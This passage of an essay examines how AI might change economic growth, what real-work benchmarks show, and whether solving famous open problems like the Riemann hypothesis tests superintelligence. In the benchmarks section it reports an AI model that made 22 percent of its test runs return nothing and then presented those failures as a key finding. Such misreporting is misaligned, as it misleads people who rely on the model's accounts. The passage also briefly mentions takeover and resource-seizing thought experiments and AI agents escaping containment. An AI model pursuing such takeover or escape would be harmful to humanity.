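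The numbers in the bottom row are not forecasts, because the formula assumes that AI does unlimited amounts of the automated work at no cost, that displaced workers are as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them, and that land, energy and materials never run short. Erdil and Besiroglu show how much the first assumption matters. If AI could do only nine times as much of each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, far too few to treat the amount of work AI can do as unlimited.

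The value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, from a study of how easily machines replace labor in the US economy. At 0.87, automating 90 percent of tasks would multiply output about 50 million times, which mainly shows that the assumption of unlimited free work no longer holds. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3, which makes bottlenecks considerably tighter.

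The assumption that workers move to other tasks matters just as much. In one exercise, Jones and Tonetti make some work infinitely productive and leave all other work unchanged. Doing this for software, which accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, would add only about 2 percent to output at σ = 0.5. Doing it for all work that can be done remotely from a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would add about 18 percent at σ = 0.3. If the displaced workers moved to other tasks and were equally good at them, the gain would be nearly 80 percent. An accountant may be able to retrain as an electrician, but that takes years, so the true effect would probably start near 18 percent and rise.

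### A jump in output or faster growth

A hundredfold rise in output would be an enormous change, but it would happen only once. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which raises the growth rate for a long time. Dan Davies, a writer on economics, thinks discussions of AI often miss the difference. In *mathematics and compounding*, Davies (2026) asks what happens in 2031 if AI replaces all the world's lawyers by 2030, since it can't replace them again. Anyone who predicts sustained growth of 20 percent a year assumes that AI will keep finding new things to improve. Davies suggests that in a more realistic utopia, everyone's living standard might reach twice that of today's Sweden and then stop rising.

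A one-time rise can still look like explosive growth while it lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu's main example is the entry in the table for 90 percent automation at σ = 0.5, where output rises a hundredfold. Output would grow about 26 percent a year if that rise took 20 years, and a little under 10 percent a year if it took 50. Growth would reach their threshold of 30 percent a year only if the rise took about 17 and a half years or less.

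Gradual automation can also look like steady growth. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, an economy that automates a constant fraction of its *remaining* tasks each year settles into constant output growth, even as people do an ever smaller share of the tasks. In the worked case with σ = 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year gives growth of about 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent requires automating about an eighth of them every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in the US economy in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so the remainder shrank by about 1.7 percent a year. By that measure, most work had already been automated before current AI arrived, and growth hardly changed.

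Full automation is different because workers no longer limit production. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because there are too few people to do the tasks that go with them. If machines do everything, a second factory produces as much as the first. Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $50 of goods a year and the economy reinvests a fifth of that. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines and its output then grow by 10 percent a year. If better technology makes the same machines produce $100 of goods, growth rises to 20 percent. Continued technical progress therefore keeps raising the growth rate.

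If AI also does all the research, output in Aghion and colleagues' model becomes infinite in a finite time. In practice, this means growth would keep accelerating until something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, limited it. They also show that this can happen with only partial automation if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly 1. The claim that every task must be automated therefore depends on tasks being hard to substitute for one another.

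One possible answer to Davies is that a fully automated economy can keep adding workers after it has replaced the lawyers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that enough hardware for the equivalent of one human worker might cost about $15,000, assuming that software matched the brain's efficiency and the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if people saved and invested a fifth of it, even with no new technology. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the high end of the estimates they used, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

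Davies could reply that more workers are useful only if people want more of what those workers make. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree, since doubling what each person consumes may be harder than doubling the number of people without new kinds of products. But they point out that bringing everyone in a country up to the living standard of its richest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude, and would need no new technology if resources were plentiful. This source of growth would eventually run out too, so Davies is probably right that in the very long run growth needs new things for people to want.

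### Forecasts of growth

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to automate the tasks and could make the necessary changes within a year, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does them.

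Davidson chose 20 percent because a single success, such as automated driving, might account for 5 percent, while by 50 percent the effects might already be transformative. About half of the world's $100 trillion output went to labor, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Ordinary growth adds about that much in three or four years, so the gain would not amount to an industrial revolution. At 100 percent, he thinks, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it aimed to.

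His best guess was that the second mark would take 10,000 times as much effective computing as the first, a measure that combines the amount of hardware with the quality of the algorithms. In his simulations, the median time between the marks was about three years, with a tenth of runs below 10 months and a tenth above 12 and a half years. The time could be this short partly because AI speeds up AI research along the way. But the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use, so it describes what AI could do more than what the economy would look like.

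Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. He based this on the tasks that firms are likely to hand over to AI soon. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. These two careful estimates differ sevenfold, which is a reason for caution about both. Neither is much use for predicting the effects of AI that can do most jobs, because a forecast of what firms will automate in ten years depends partly on an assumption about how good the AI will be.

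Jones and Tonetti calculate that the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Across the sector, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, so the gain comes from moving more tasks to machines. The weakest part of the evidence is the rate of automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a method they call "heroic". When they halved the rate, the 3.6 points fell to 0.1.

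They then project the model forward. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Their examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

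If such tasks remain forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, about 0.5 percent a year. But in the slower scenario, the paths to explosive growth and to near-stagnation look the same for about 75 years, so growth statistics would give no early sign of which one the world was on.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) seems to differ from Jones and Tonetti mainly on timing. Bayesian Investor found much of Jones's talk on the work sensible, but still expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Even at σ = 0.3, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 27-fold in the worked case once workers have moved to the remaining tasks. Bottlenecks produce slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's projections only because the remaining human tasks are automated slowly.

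Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are unusual in expecting AI capabilities to explode without economic growth doing the same. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent, which would itself be a massive change. They are responding to people such as Amodei, who has said AI could bring growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. According to Moll and Imas, even Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. Both forecasts could be right, since Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

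### Why adoption may be slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting them, which happens only as fast as people and institutions can change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganized the work around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

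The comparison is weaker for an AI that can use the tools an office already has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organizes calendars, and installs and tests software. A firm doesn't have to rebuild anything to try such a model, though it may have to reorganize before it saves much. Someone still has to check the work, decide who is responsible for errors, and find a use for the time saved.

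Regulation could also slow adoption, but Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They give the example of England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and workers anyway, and Parliament had abandoned the restrictions by the 1840s. This is decent evidence that governments struggle to keep a profitable technology from spreading abroad. It is less relevant to domestic rules that require a human doctor or judge. Those rules are much easier to enforce, and they create the kind of bottleneck that the growth models describe.

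Some people who expect AI to have very large effects doubt that those effects will come mainly from brilliant research. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Besiroglu, interviewed with Erdil, compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power increased dramatically, but many other changes were perhaps equally important. Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter that most of AI's value will come from broad automation. On this view, an AI that can do a little of everything might transform the economy sooner than one superb at science.

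### Whether remote work is enough

Current AI systems work mostly through computers, so it matters whether they could transform the economy without robots. In Jones and Tonetti's example, making all remote-capable work free raises output by 18 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. If workers move freely into other jobs, the gain at σ = 0.5 rises to 125 percent. These gains are large, but they happen only once and are far smaller than the growth that followed the industrial revolution, so in this model automating remote work alone is not enough to transform the economy.

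The boundary between cognitive and physical work is less sharp than it is in the model. Davidson counts the mental part of physical jobs as cognitive work, such as a plumber making sense of what is under the sink. An AI might do that part through a camera and an earpiece while a person with little training turned the wrench. The job would still need a person, but displaced office workers could move into physical work much more easily, as is assumed in the more optimistic figures.

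Remote work also includes designing robots and the factories that make them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated cheap, capable robots as a separate step toward transformative AGI and gave it a 60 percent chance by 2043, assuming that suitable AI already existed. They noted that robots were much worse than human bodies and that some basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort, but they expected AGI to speed up progress. Price may be a smaller problem than handling work like nursing, which changes from minute to minute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a figure of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. Running 12 hours a day for five years, it would cost less than $5 an hour, not counting power and repairs, but it only repeats one movement in a space built for it.

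AI that can do only remote work might be enough to transform the world if it leads to robots that do most of the remaining work. Building the robots would add time, probably years, even if designing them takes weeks.

Economic output is also only one of AI's effects. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks, because breaking one link is enough to do a lot of damage. For example, an AI that can only write software could help someone shut down a hospital, even though it could not run one.

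### What tests of real work have found

Several groups have tried to measure directly how much paid work AI can do. GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices and find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. Professionals compare an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had equaled or beaten the experts in 70.9 percent of comparisons.

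A month later, the same model did far worse on another set of professional tasks. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 480 tasks that experienced professionals estimated would take them one to two hours. The agent works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, with the files and software a person would have. The best of eight models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24 percent of the tasks on the first attempt, and GPT-5.2 came second. These scores are nearly a year old and are a poor guide to today's models. But the gap between the two tests is informative, because producing a good document from clear instructions is easier than finding out what it should contain.

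Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the criteria they would use for an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each.

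That is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and put in so much information that the chart was hard to read.

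The overall result was the same for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's general capability index. However, two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out what mattered.

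Epoch's employees know what good work looks like in their own jobs, which makes this test more realistic than most. But it covers only a few kinds of work at one small research organization, and a score of 65 percent on a list of criteria doesn't mean that AI can automate 65 percent of the work. The easiest criteria may make up most of that score. Progress can also be sudden in practice. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

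The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance work. It consists of 240 real projects in 23 fields, and the AI succeeds only if a paying client would accept its work. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article gives early results, in which the best agent automated 2.5 percent of projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent. Nearly half of the failures were below professional quality, and more than a third were incomplete or had faulty files. These figures show how low scores can be when only finished work counts, but they are useful mainly as a starting point because GPT-5 is now well behind the best models.

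### Reliability

The evaluation group METR measures a different dimension of breadth, the length of tasks an AI can do. It records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate. This length, called the AI's time horizon, is measured in human working time, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in much less time.

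Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon sharply. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent reliability but only 70 minutes at 80 percent. METR's method fits a smooth curve to success rates, and a curve of that kind through these two points would put the horizon at about 18 minutes for 90 percent reliability and about 20 seconds for 99 percent. The 99 percent figure is a long extrapolation and could easily be wrong by a large factor.

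Which of these numbers matters depends on how hard it is to check the AI's work. If a programmer can run a test that immediately shows whether the code works, an AI that succeeds half the time is very useful, since it can try again. But if an AI running payroll would pay the wrong people one month in five, that is a serious problem, so someone has to check its work, and that person becomes the bottleneck. AI could therefore do nearly every task in a job some of the time and still leave most of the job to people.

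Skills are also uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Scores can vary widely even on the same test. Huxiu describes a 37-point difference on one set of problems, depending on the interface the model used. Any single figure for the share of work that AI can do should therefore come with a wide margin of error.

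### From more work to more output

Even in software, where AI does some of its best work, writing code is only part of the job. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding takes a third of the time spent on a release, Amdahl's law implies that making it instant would produce only 50 percent more releases.

Bottlenecks can also exist outside the firm. Users have limited time and attention for new software, however cheaply companies can produce it. For some products, automating the whole production process might therefore add little that people value.

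Huxiu reports that an AI running an entire business, a small shop in San Francisco, fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without accounting for the consequences and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little, and many new shops run by people lose money too. But the AI made its mistakes in tasks that people don't usually think of as hard for a computer. The same article cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Young people may be an exception, since employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than expected.

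## Depth of skill, and famous open problems as its test

Depth of skill is how hard a problem an AI can solve given plenty of time. It is separate from breadth, since an AI could do every ordinary job and still never have an idea beyond the reach of a good professional. Bostrom calls the extreme case quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. To explain it, he compares people with other animals, and also mentions people with narrow deficits such as congenital amusia, who cannot make sense of a melody however often they hear it. All humans may similarly lack talents that a different kind of mind could have.

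More people may not make up for a lack of depth. Suppose a problem needs one insight, and a group can have it only if its best member can. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people is about three standard deviations above average, the best of a million about five, and the best of the world's eight billion a little over six. Going from a million people to everyone alive adds only about one and a half standard deviations, and even then the group would almost certainly include nobody at ten. Nobody knows whether ability still follows a bell curve that far from the average, and the calculation ignores how people build on each other's ideas.

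Small differences in skill can also compound, according to Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*. A programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long on each needs four times as long to finish the project. Large projects have many layers of planning. A factor of two at each of ten layers would make the weaker worker about a thousand times slower, so in practice they would never finish.

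The essay illustrates this with a puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride toward each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15. One can find the fly's total distance by adding up its trips (12 miles, then a fifth of that, and so on forever), or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. In a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann answered instantly and, when someone mentioned the trick, said he had summed the series. Enough speed can make up for missing the shortcut on an easy puzzle, but on a hard one the longer method may take billions of years, in which case only a better idea will help.

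### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known argument that a modest change in a mind can have huge effects compares humans with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the dangers of AI, make it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra module for engineering. Some of the wiring differs, and our prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main visible difference is that our brains are three or four times larger. Although that growth was gradual, humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees have not.

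Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.99 new ones on average, after 1,000 generations only about one neutron is left for every 23,000 at the start. If each leads to 1.01, there are about 21,000 for every one at the start. The physics is the same in both cases, but a tiny change in one number turns a reaction that dies out into one that explodes. They think intelligence probably has at least one threshold like this, and that AI may cross another.

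An obvious objection is that our advantage over chimpanzees may come less from the power of one brain than from our ability to pass on what we learn. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for only the last 12,000 or so, so people with roughly modern brains lived as foragers for some 96 percent of that time. A person raised alone in a forest would not invent the wheel. Brain size alone clearly can't explain the advantage either, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours.

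Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the crucial change may have been communication, or several factors that all had to be good enough at once. They also point out that AI has had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so the thresholds our ancestors crossed may not be thresholds for AI. I would make this last claim more strongly.

If culture was the decisive step, AI took it when it trained on our books, and there may be no second jump of the same kind. Model size is also weak evidence for a second jump. By an unofficial estimate that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, models grew a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4. That is five quadruplings, each roughly equal to the difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans. GPT-4 was much more useful than GPT-2, but not five chimpanzee-to-human steps more powerful. The comparison with chimpanzees makes it plausible that thresholds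 exist, but it doesn't show whether one lies just above human level.

### Whether returns to skill flatten

Even if much smarter minds are possible, extra skill may bring smaller and smaller benefits. A perfect tic-tac-toe player does no better than a careful child, because both can always force a draw. Second Thoughts notes that computers beat people at multiplication by an astronomical factor and at chess by much less. Even with vast time to study the opening, chess engines mostly choose moves that people had been playing for decades. The essay suggests that the advantage may shrink further in more open-ended fields, perhaps because the number of possibilities grows so fast that each gain in ability is harder to achieve than the last.

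The essay left open whether skill has a ceiling close to the level of the best humans, and results in mathematics have since given some evidence that it does not. Research mathematics is far more open-ended than chess, and in 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve. Other fields could still be different, because the value of deeper skill depends on how often projects are held up by a missing idea.

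### What computational complexity rules out

Some people argue that mathematics itself limits what any mind can do. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 20 cities, there are already about 60 million billion possible trips. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture that P does not equal NP), but nobody has proved it.

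If they are right, the limit applies to superintelligence too. It also explains why speed alone helps little with such problems. When a method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, a computer a million times faster can handle problems only about 20 units larger. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need around ten trillion years to try every 128-bit encryption key.

But *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that these results concern methods that must work on every case. A particular case may have a regularity that a clever solver can exploit, an approximate answer may be good enough, or the problem may be avoidable. In 2006 mathematicians established the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, far too many for trial and error. Engineers also design engines without testing every possible arrangement of metal. A reader commenting on the essay suggests that intelligence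 must eventually come down to trying things out. Even if so, a better mind needs fewer tries, and how many fewer is an empirical question that complexity theory does not answer.

Complexity theory is even less informative about a single open problem. For any fixed yes-or-no question, there is a fast program that simply prints the correct answer. All the difficulty is in finding out which answer is correct, and the theory doesn't measure that. The theory is relevant to mathematics mainly because it distinguishes finding a proof from checking one. Checking takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. This difference is a large part of why people chose open problems as a test of AI.

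### How the Riemann hypothesis became a test

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which Riemann extended to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann guessed that all the remaining zeros have a real part of ½.

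These zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value differs from the estimate given by Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, Gauss's estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

The hypothesis has also appeared in discussions of dangerous AI, as a goal given to the machine. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, seems to have been the first to imagine a machine that takes over the world's resources to work on it. Yudkowsky discussed a version of this scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Bostrom used another in his 2014 book, in which the AI turns the solar system, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware.

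That story is about a badly specified goal. More computing power always makes the AI a little more likely to succeed, and nothing in its instructions gives it a reason to stop. The danger comes from the abilities it needs to seize and rebuild a solar system. Its skill at mathematics hardly matters, and the story would work just as well if someone had asked for as many digits of pi as possible.

At least one mathematician has treated the ability to solve a famous open problem as a sign of dangerous skill in an AI. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a Harvard workshop in October 2024 where a journalist asked whether it mattered if a human or an AI solved the problem. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, replied that an AI that could do it "is not one I'd want to meet" and added that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the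 least of our problems".

After Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that people had been naming it as the obvious "coal mine canary" for three decades (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Sutherland's comment fits that description, but the older thought experiments don't, because they were never about how clever an AI must be to find a proof.

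Elon Musk went further, saying that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would exceed current human ability and so meet his definition of superintelligence, as EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* (2026) reported on December 7. The article does not say where or when he said it. He had already declared that superintelligence had arrived in a post on November 22, which GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026) reproduces: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity."

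Musk's definition is much weaker than Bostrom's, which covers virtually all domains. Computers have already done things that no human has done. In 1976 a computer checked nearly two thousand cases in the first proof of the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map. People had worked out the method, but no one could realistically have checked all the cases by hand.

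### Moving the bar

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks people should stick to the standards they set before AI met them. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, he and other sceptics would have called it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over without warning. They would have expected to see warning signs first, and would have said that the time to panic was when those signs appeared. AI agents would escape from containment and work together to hack websites, and then AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

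A week before Aaronson's post, OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Aaronson thinks that in 2006 he would have agreed that the news of the past few weeks looked like the start of an AI singularity, and he won't take that back now. He objects to people who say after each success that nobody ever doubted it, and then name some other feat that would really change their minds. His own claim is fairly limited. He thinks the singularity has started but is very unevenly distributed, and that chores like unloading the dishwasher are still left to him.

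A standard set in advance is valuable because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result. But it may rest on a mistaken belief about which abilities go together. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence were right to change the standard, because they had learned that a program could excel at chess without it.

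It is reasonable to revise a test if there is evidence that an AI can have the ability it measures without the ability that matters, but much less so if the only reason is that an AI has passed. Anyone who revises a test should say in advance what would count next time. Even sincere experts have had trouble keeping up with AI's progress. In July 2026 Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which came less than two months later, was 166 pages long.

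Some replacement tests are nearly impossible to pass quickly. The mathematician Olle Häggström describes one in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026). Less than a week after the news of the proof, a colleague told him that AI can't be creative because it has never *posed* a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström points out that mathematicians take years to recognize a question as important, and that AI had been capable of independent mathematical research for less than a year.

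### Tests from physics

Tests from physics depend less on someone having already stated the question precisely. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to about 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Second Thoughts explains that this discovery is so impressive because it might have taken much longer without Einstein's intuitive leap, whereas other physicists would probably have found special relativity soon, since there was experimental evidence for it. The essay slightly overstates the case when it says that no observation of the time required general relativity, because astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory does not explain.

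Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a harder test in Berlin in September 2025 to the physicist David Deutsch, who doubted that language models were on the way to general intelligence. Altman asked whether Deutsch would change his mind if a future GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that he would.

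| Test | Is the answer already known? | How can people check it? | Who chooses the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Not before 2026 | A computer checks the proof | Riemann chose it in 1859 |
| Rediscover general relativity | Yes | Compare it with Einstein's theory | The testers |
| Discover quantum gravity and explain how | No | Experts judge the theory, and experiments may take decades | Partly the AI |

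Both physics tests have practical drawbacks. Hassabis's test would require training a capable model on the much smaller body of writing that survives from before 1911, and keeping every later idea out of both the data and the testers' prompts. A model could fail because it had too little training data. For quantum gravity, physicists already have candidate theories but no good way to choose between them, since the effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the largest particle collider. Deutsch's verdict would therefore depend on how good the explanation was, and experts could disagree about that for a long time.

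### What an instant solution would require

People sometimes say that to transform the world, an AI must be able to solve any famous open problem the moment someone asks. This standard combines five demands, which matter for different reasons.

Depth is whether the AI can find a solution at all, and partial results are a poor guide to this. According to Scientific American, Anthropic employees asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis a few months before it was proved, but Claude soon gave up and worked on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros have a real part of ½, and Claude raised this to 67.2 percent. Even 100 percent would not have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can still make up a vanishing share. (In the same sense, 100 percent of whole numbers are not perfect squares.) The Oxford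 mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from Claude's result to the hypothesis itself, yet the full proof came that November.

Speed matters less than the word "instant" suggests. The earlier attempt took a day and a half, during which Claude coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote 31 million tokens, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The problem had been open for 167 years, so a solution in an hour would have been no better than one in a month. Speed becomes important when there are thousands of problems to solve or when people need time to react. An instant solution would also suggest that the AI might be able to solve much harder problems.

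How independently an AI can work determines whether human experts remain a bottleneck. Alpöge wrote that he guided Claude through the Riemann proof before it "began to leave me in awe", as Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. First Proof, a set of research problems that mathematicians prepared for AI, bans human mathematical help because it is hard to tell afterward who contributed what. The work on Navier–Stokes built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered. Every human mathematician also builds on others' work, so using earlier ideas doesn't disqualify an AI. But if each discovery needs a leading expert to guide the AI, the number of such experts limits how many discoveries there will be.

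Cost matters mostly for bulk work. Aaronson puts the computing cost for Navier–Stokes at $15 million or more, which is at least 15 times the $1 million prize and about $90,000 a page. A government would pay that much for a decisive weapon, but few companies would pay it to fix an ordinary engineering problem.

Range is the hardest requirement to judge from the news. If an AI has a 2 percent chance of solving each of 500 famous problems, it will solve about ten, and the headlines will cover only those ten. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that solving the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than earlier successes. Until then, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis beforehand.

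A single problem is still a small sample, though. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed the possibility that AI's mathematical ability will stay jagged for a long time, excellent on some problems and weak on others. A fairer test would fix a long and varied list of problems in advance and count the failures too. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research questions, is a step toward such a test.

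### Why these tests appeal, and what they leave out

Famous open problems are attractive tests because people name them in advance, the best humans have failed to solve them, and others can check the answer. An AI can't have memorized a proof that nobody has written. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it even if no human has yet understood it, so nobody has to trust the company that announces it.

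The long history of failure is slightly misleading, however. The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, but mathematicians did not spend all that time working on it. Maynard, who with Larry Guth made the biggest advance in decades, said he spent little time on it because he had no good idea how to start. Most researchers prefer problems they can make progress on. A problem's fame also gives only a lower limit on its difficulty, so an AI slightly better than the best mathematicians might solve many such problems in quick succession and look much further ahead of them than it is.

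Famous open problems also don't test whether an AI can choose a good question, because generations of mathematicians have already found them worth pursuing. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, told The Washington Post (2026) that a geologist could ask for the average color of a rock on Earth, but that the question would probably not be interesting. Scientists have to work out which directions are fruitful, and in June she thought AI had not yet mastered this.

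Proving a theorem also doesn't require acting in a world where other people and events can interfere. Someone who builds a factory has to deal with suppliers, weather and a planning office, and can't start over whenever a step fails.

Many important tasks have no answer to check. The World Economic Forum (2026) gives the example of asking a superintelligent AI to grow the economy and solve inequality. Solving inequality could mean equal incomes or equal opportunities, and people disagree about how much growth to give up for either. No computer can verify that such a problem is solved until people agree on what a solution would be.

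### Sufficient, necessary or a warning sign

Solving famous problems is not enough to transform the world. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes little outside mathematics by itself, partly because mathematicians had long assumed it was true, and hundreds of papers had already proved results that hold if it is. EconoTimes quotes the crypto research firm K33 as saying that the draft proof does not show that anyone can break Bitcoin's cryptography.

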